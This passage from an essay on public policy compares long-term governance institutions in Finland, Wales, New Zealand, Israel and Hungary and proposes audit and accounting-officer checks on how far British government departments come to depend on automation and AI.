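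In November 2026, a cyber attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the country's benefits. Officials took services offline as a precaution, though payments continued. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. He asked the department for an expert-led review with lessons for the rest of government, and also asked for a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. With little extra effort, the reviewers could also ask how much of the work staff could have done if the systems had stayed down for a month.

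### Institutions built to look ahead

Several countries have tried setting up permanent bodies to consider long-term questions. Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. It has 17 members, and once each parliamentary term it responds to a government report on the country's long-term prospects. Because it seldom handles bills, its members are free to study a subject for years, but other committees can ignore its work. Its supporters can show that it has introduced many politicians to long-term thinking, though it is hard to name a law that passed or failed because of it.

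A 2015 law gave Wales a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how public bodies plan for the long term and make recommendations. The bodies must follow these unless they publish a good reason not to. Supporters of the role often cite the commissioner's opposition to a motorway around Newport, which was expected to cost about £1.6 billion. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford gave the cost and the environmental damage as his reasons, so he might have made the same decision without a commissioner. In the same year, a judge refused to let campaigners use the law to challenge a school closure, finding the law's central duty vague and aspirational.

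New Zealand's long-term insights briefings are a better model for this problem. Every three years, each government department had to publish an analysis of future trends, risks and opportunities. The department's minister had to present it to Parliament, where a committee could question the officials. A welfare department would have been well placed to write a briefing on its own reliance on AI. But the departments had completed only one round when a 2025 bill proposed replacing these briefings with a single one, written by the prime minister's department for the prime minister.

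RNZ's *MPs hear submissions on Public Service Bill* (2025) reports that David Wilson, the clerk of New Zealand's parliament, objected that most committees would lose a document they used to scrutinise departments. He accepted that the briefings needed better coordination, and suggested that the prime minister's department could coordinate them while other departments kept writing their own. The proposed change would also have left the subject of gradual disempowerment to the part of government that answers most directly to the prime minister, who gains from a cheaper and more obedient state. One round of briefings is too few to show whether they changed decisions.

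Institutions with more power have tended not to last. Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and let it examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion on them. After the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint another. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to that of a deputy ombudsman within four years. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that politicians can safely ignore an adviser without power and have a motive to remove one who gets in the way, and future generations can't vote to protect either one.

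### Using officials who already have the power

An audit office is harder to abolish, because legislators need it to find out where public money went. Britain's National Audit Office is independent of ministers, has a legal right to see departments' documents, and reports to the House of Commons. It isn't allowed to question a policy's aims, but it could examine whether a department that saved £3 million on caseworkers had risked a much larger loss. It could also choose the old claims for the clerks' yearly test and keep the answers itself, so that the department couldn't prepare for the test.

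Auditors can't force a department to act, but the British system has a procedure that could be adapted. The most senior official in each department is its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how it spends money. If a minister proposes spending that the official considers poor value or unworkable, the official can ask for a written order. The minister can still go ahead by giving the order, but it normally becomes public and the auditors see it. The government could require the same procedure before any automation that would leave a department unable to do its most urgent work by hand.

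That would satisfy all three parts of ownership without creating a new body. The accounting officer would be responsible, the auditors would report, and after a failed test the minister would have to sign or change the plan. Ministers could still choose full automation, and some would sign without much thought. Accounting officers may also hesitate to confront a minister over a danger that might appear only after both have left. Even so, the arrangement would record who made the decision and when, whereas departments can now make it without noticing.

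The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal forecaster, already projects public finances decades ahead and could report each year how much tax revenue depends on people's work. That report would cover only the state. No comparable body could take responsibility for culture, and creating one would be unwise. An agency responsible for whether citizens form their beliefs independently of AI would have to judge which beliefs were really their own, and a government that controlled such an agency could damage self-rule more than AI would.
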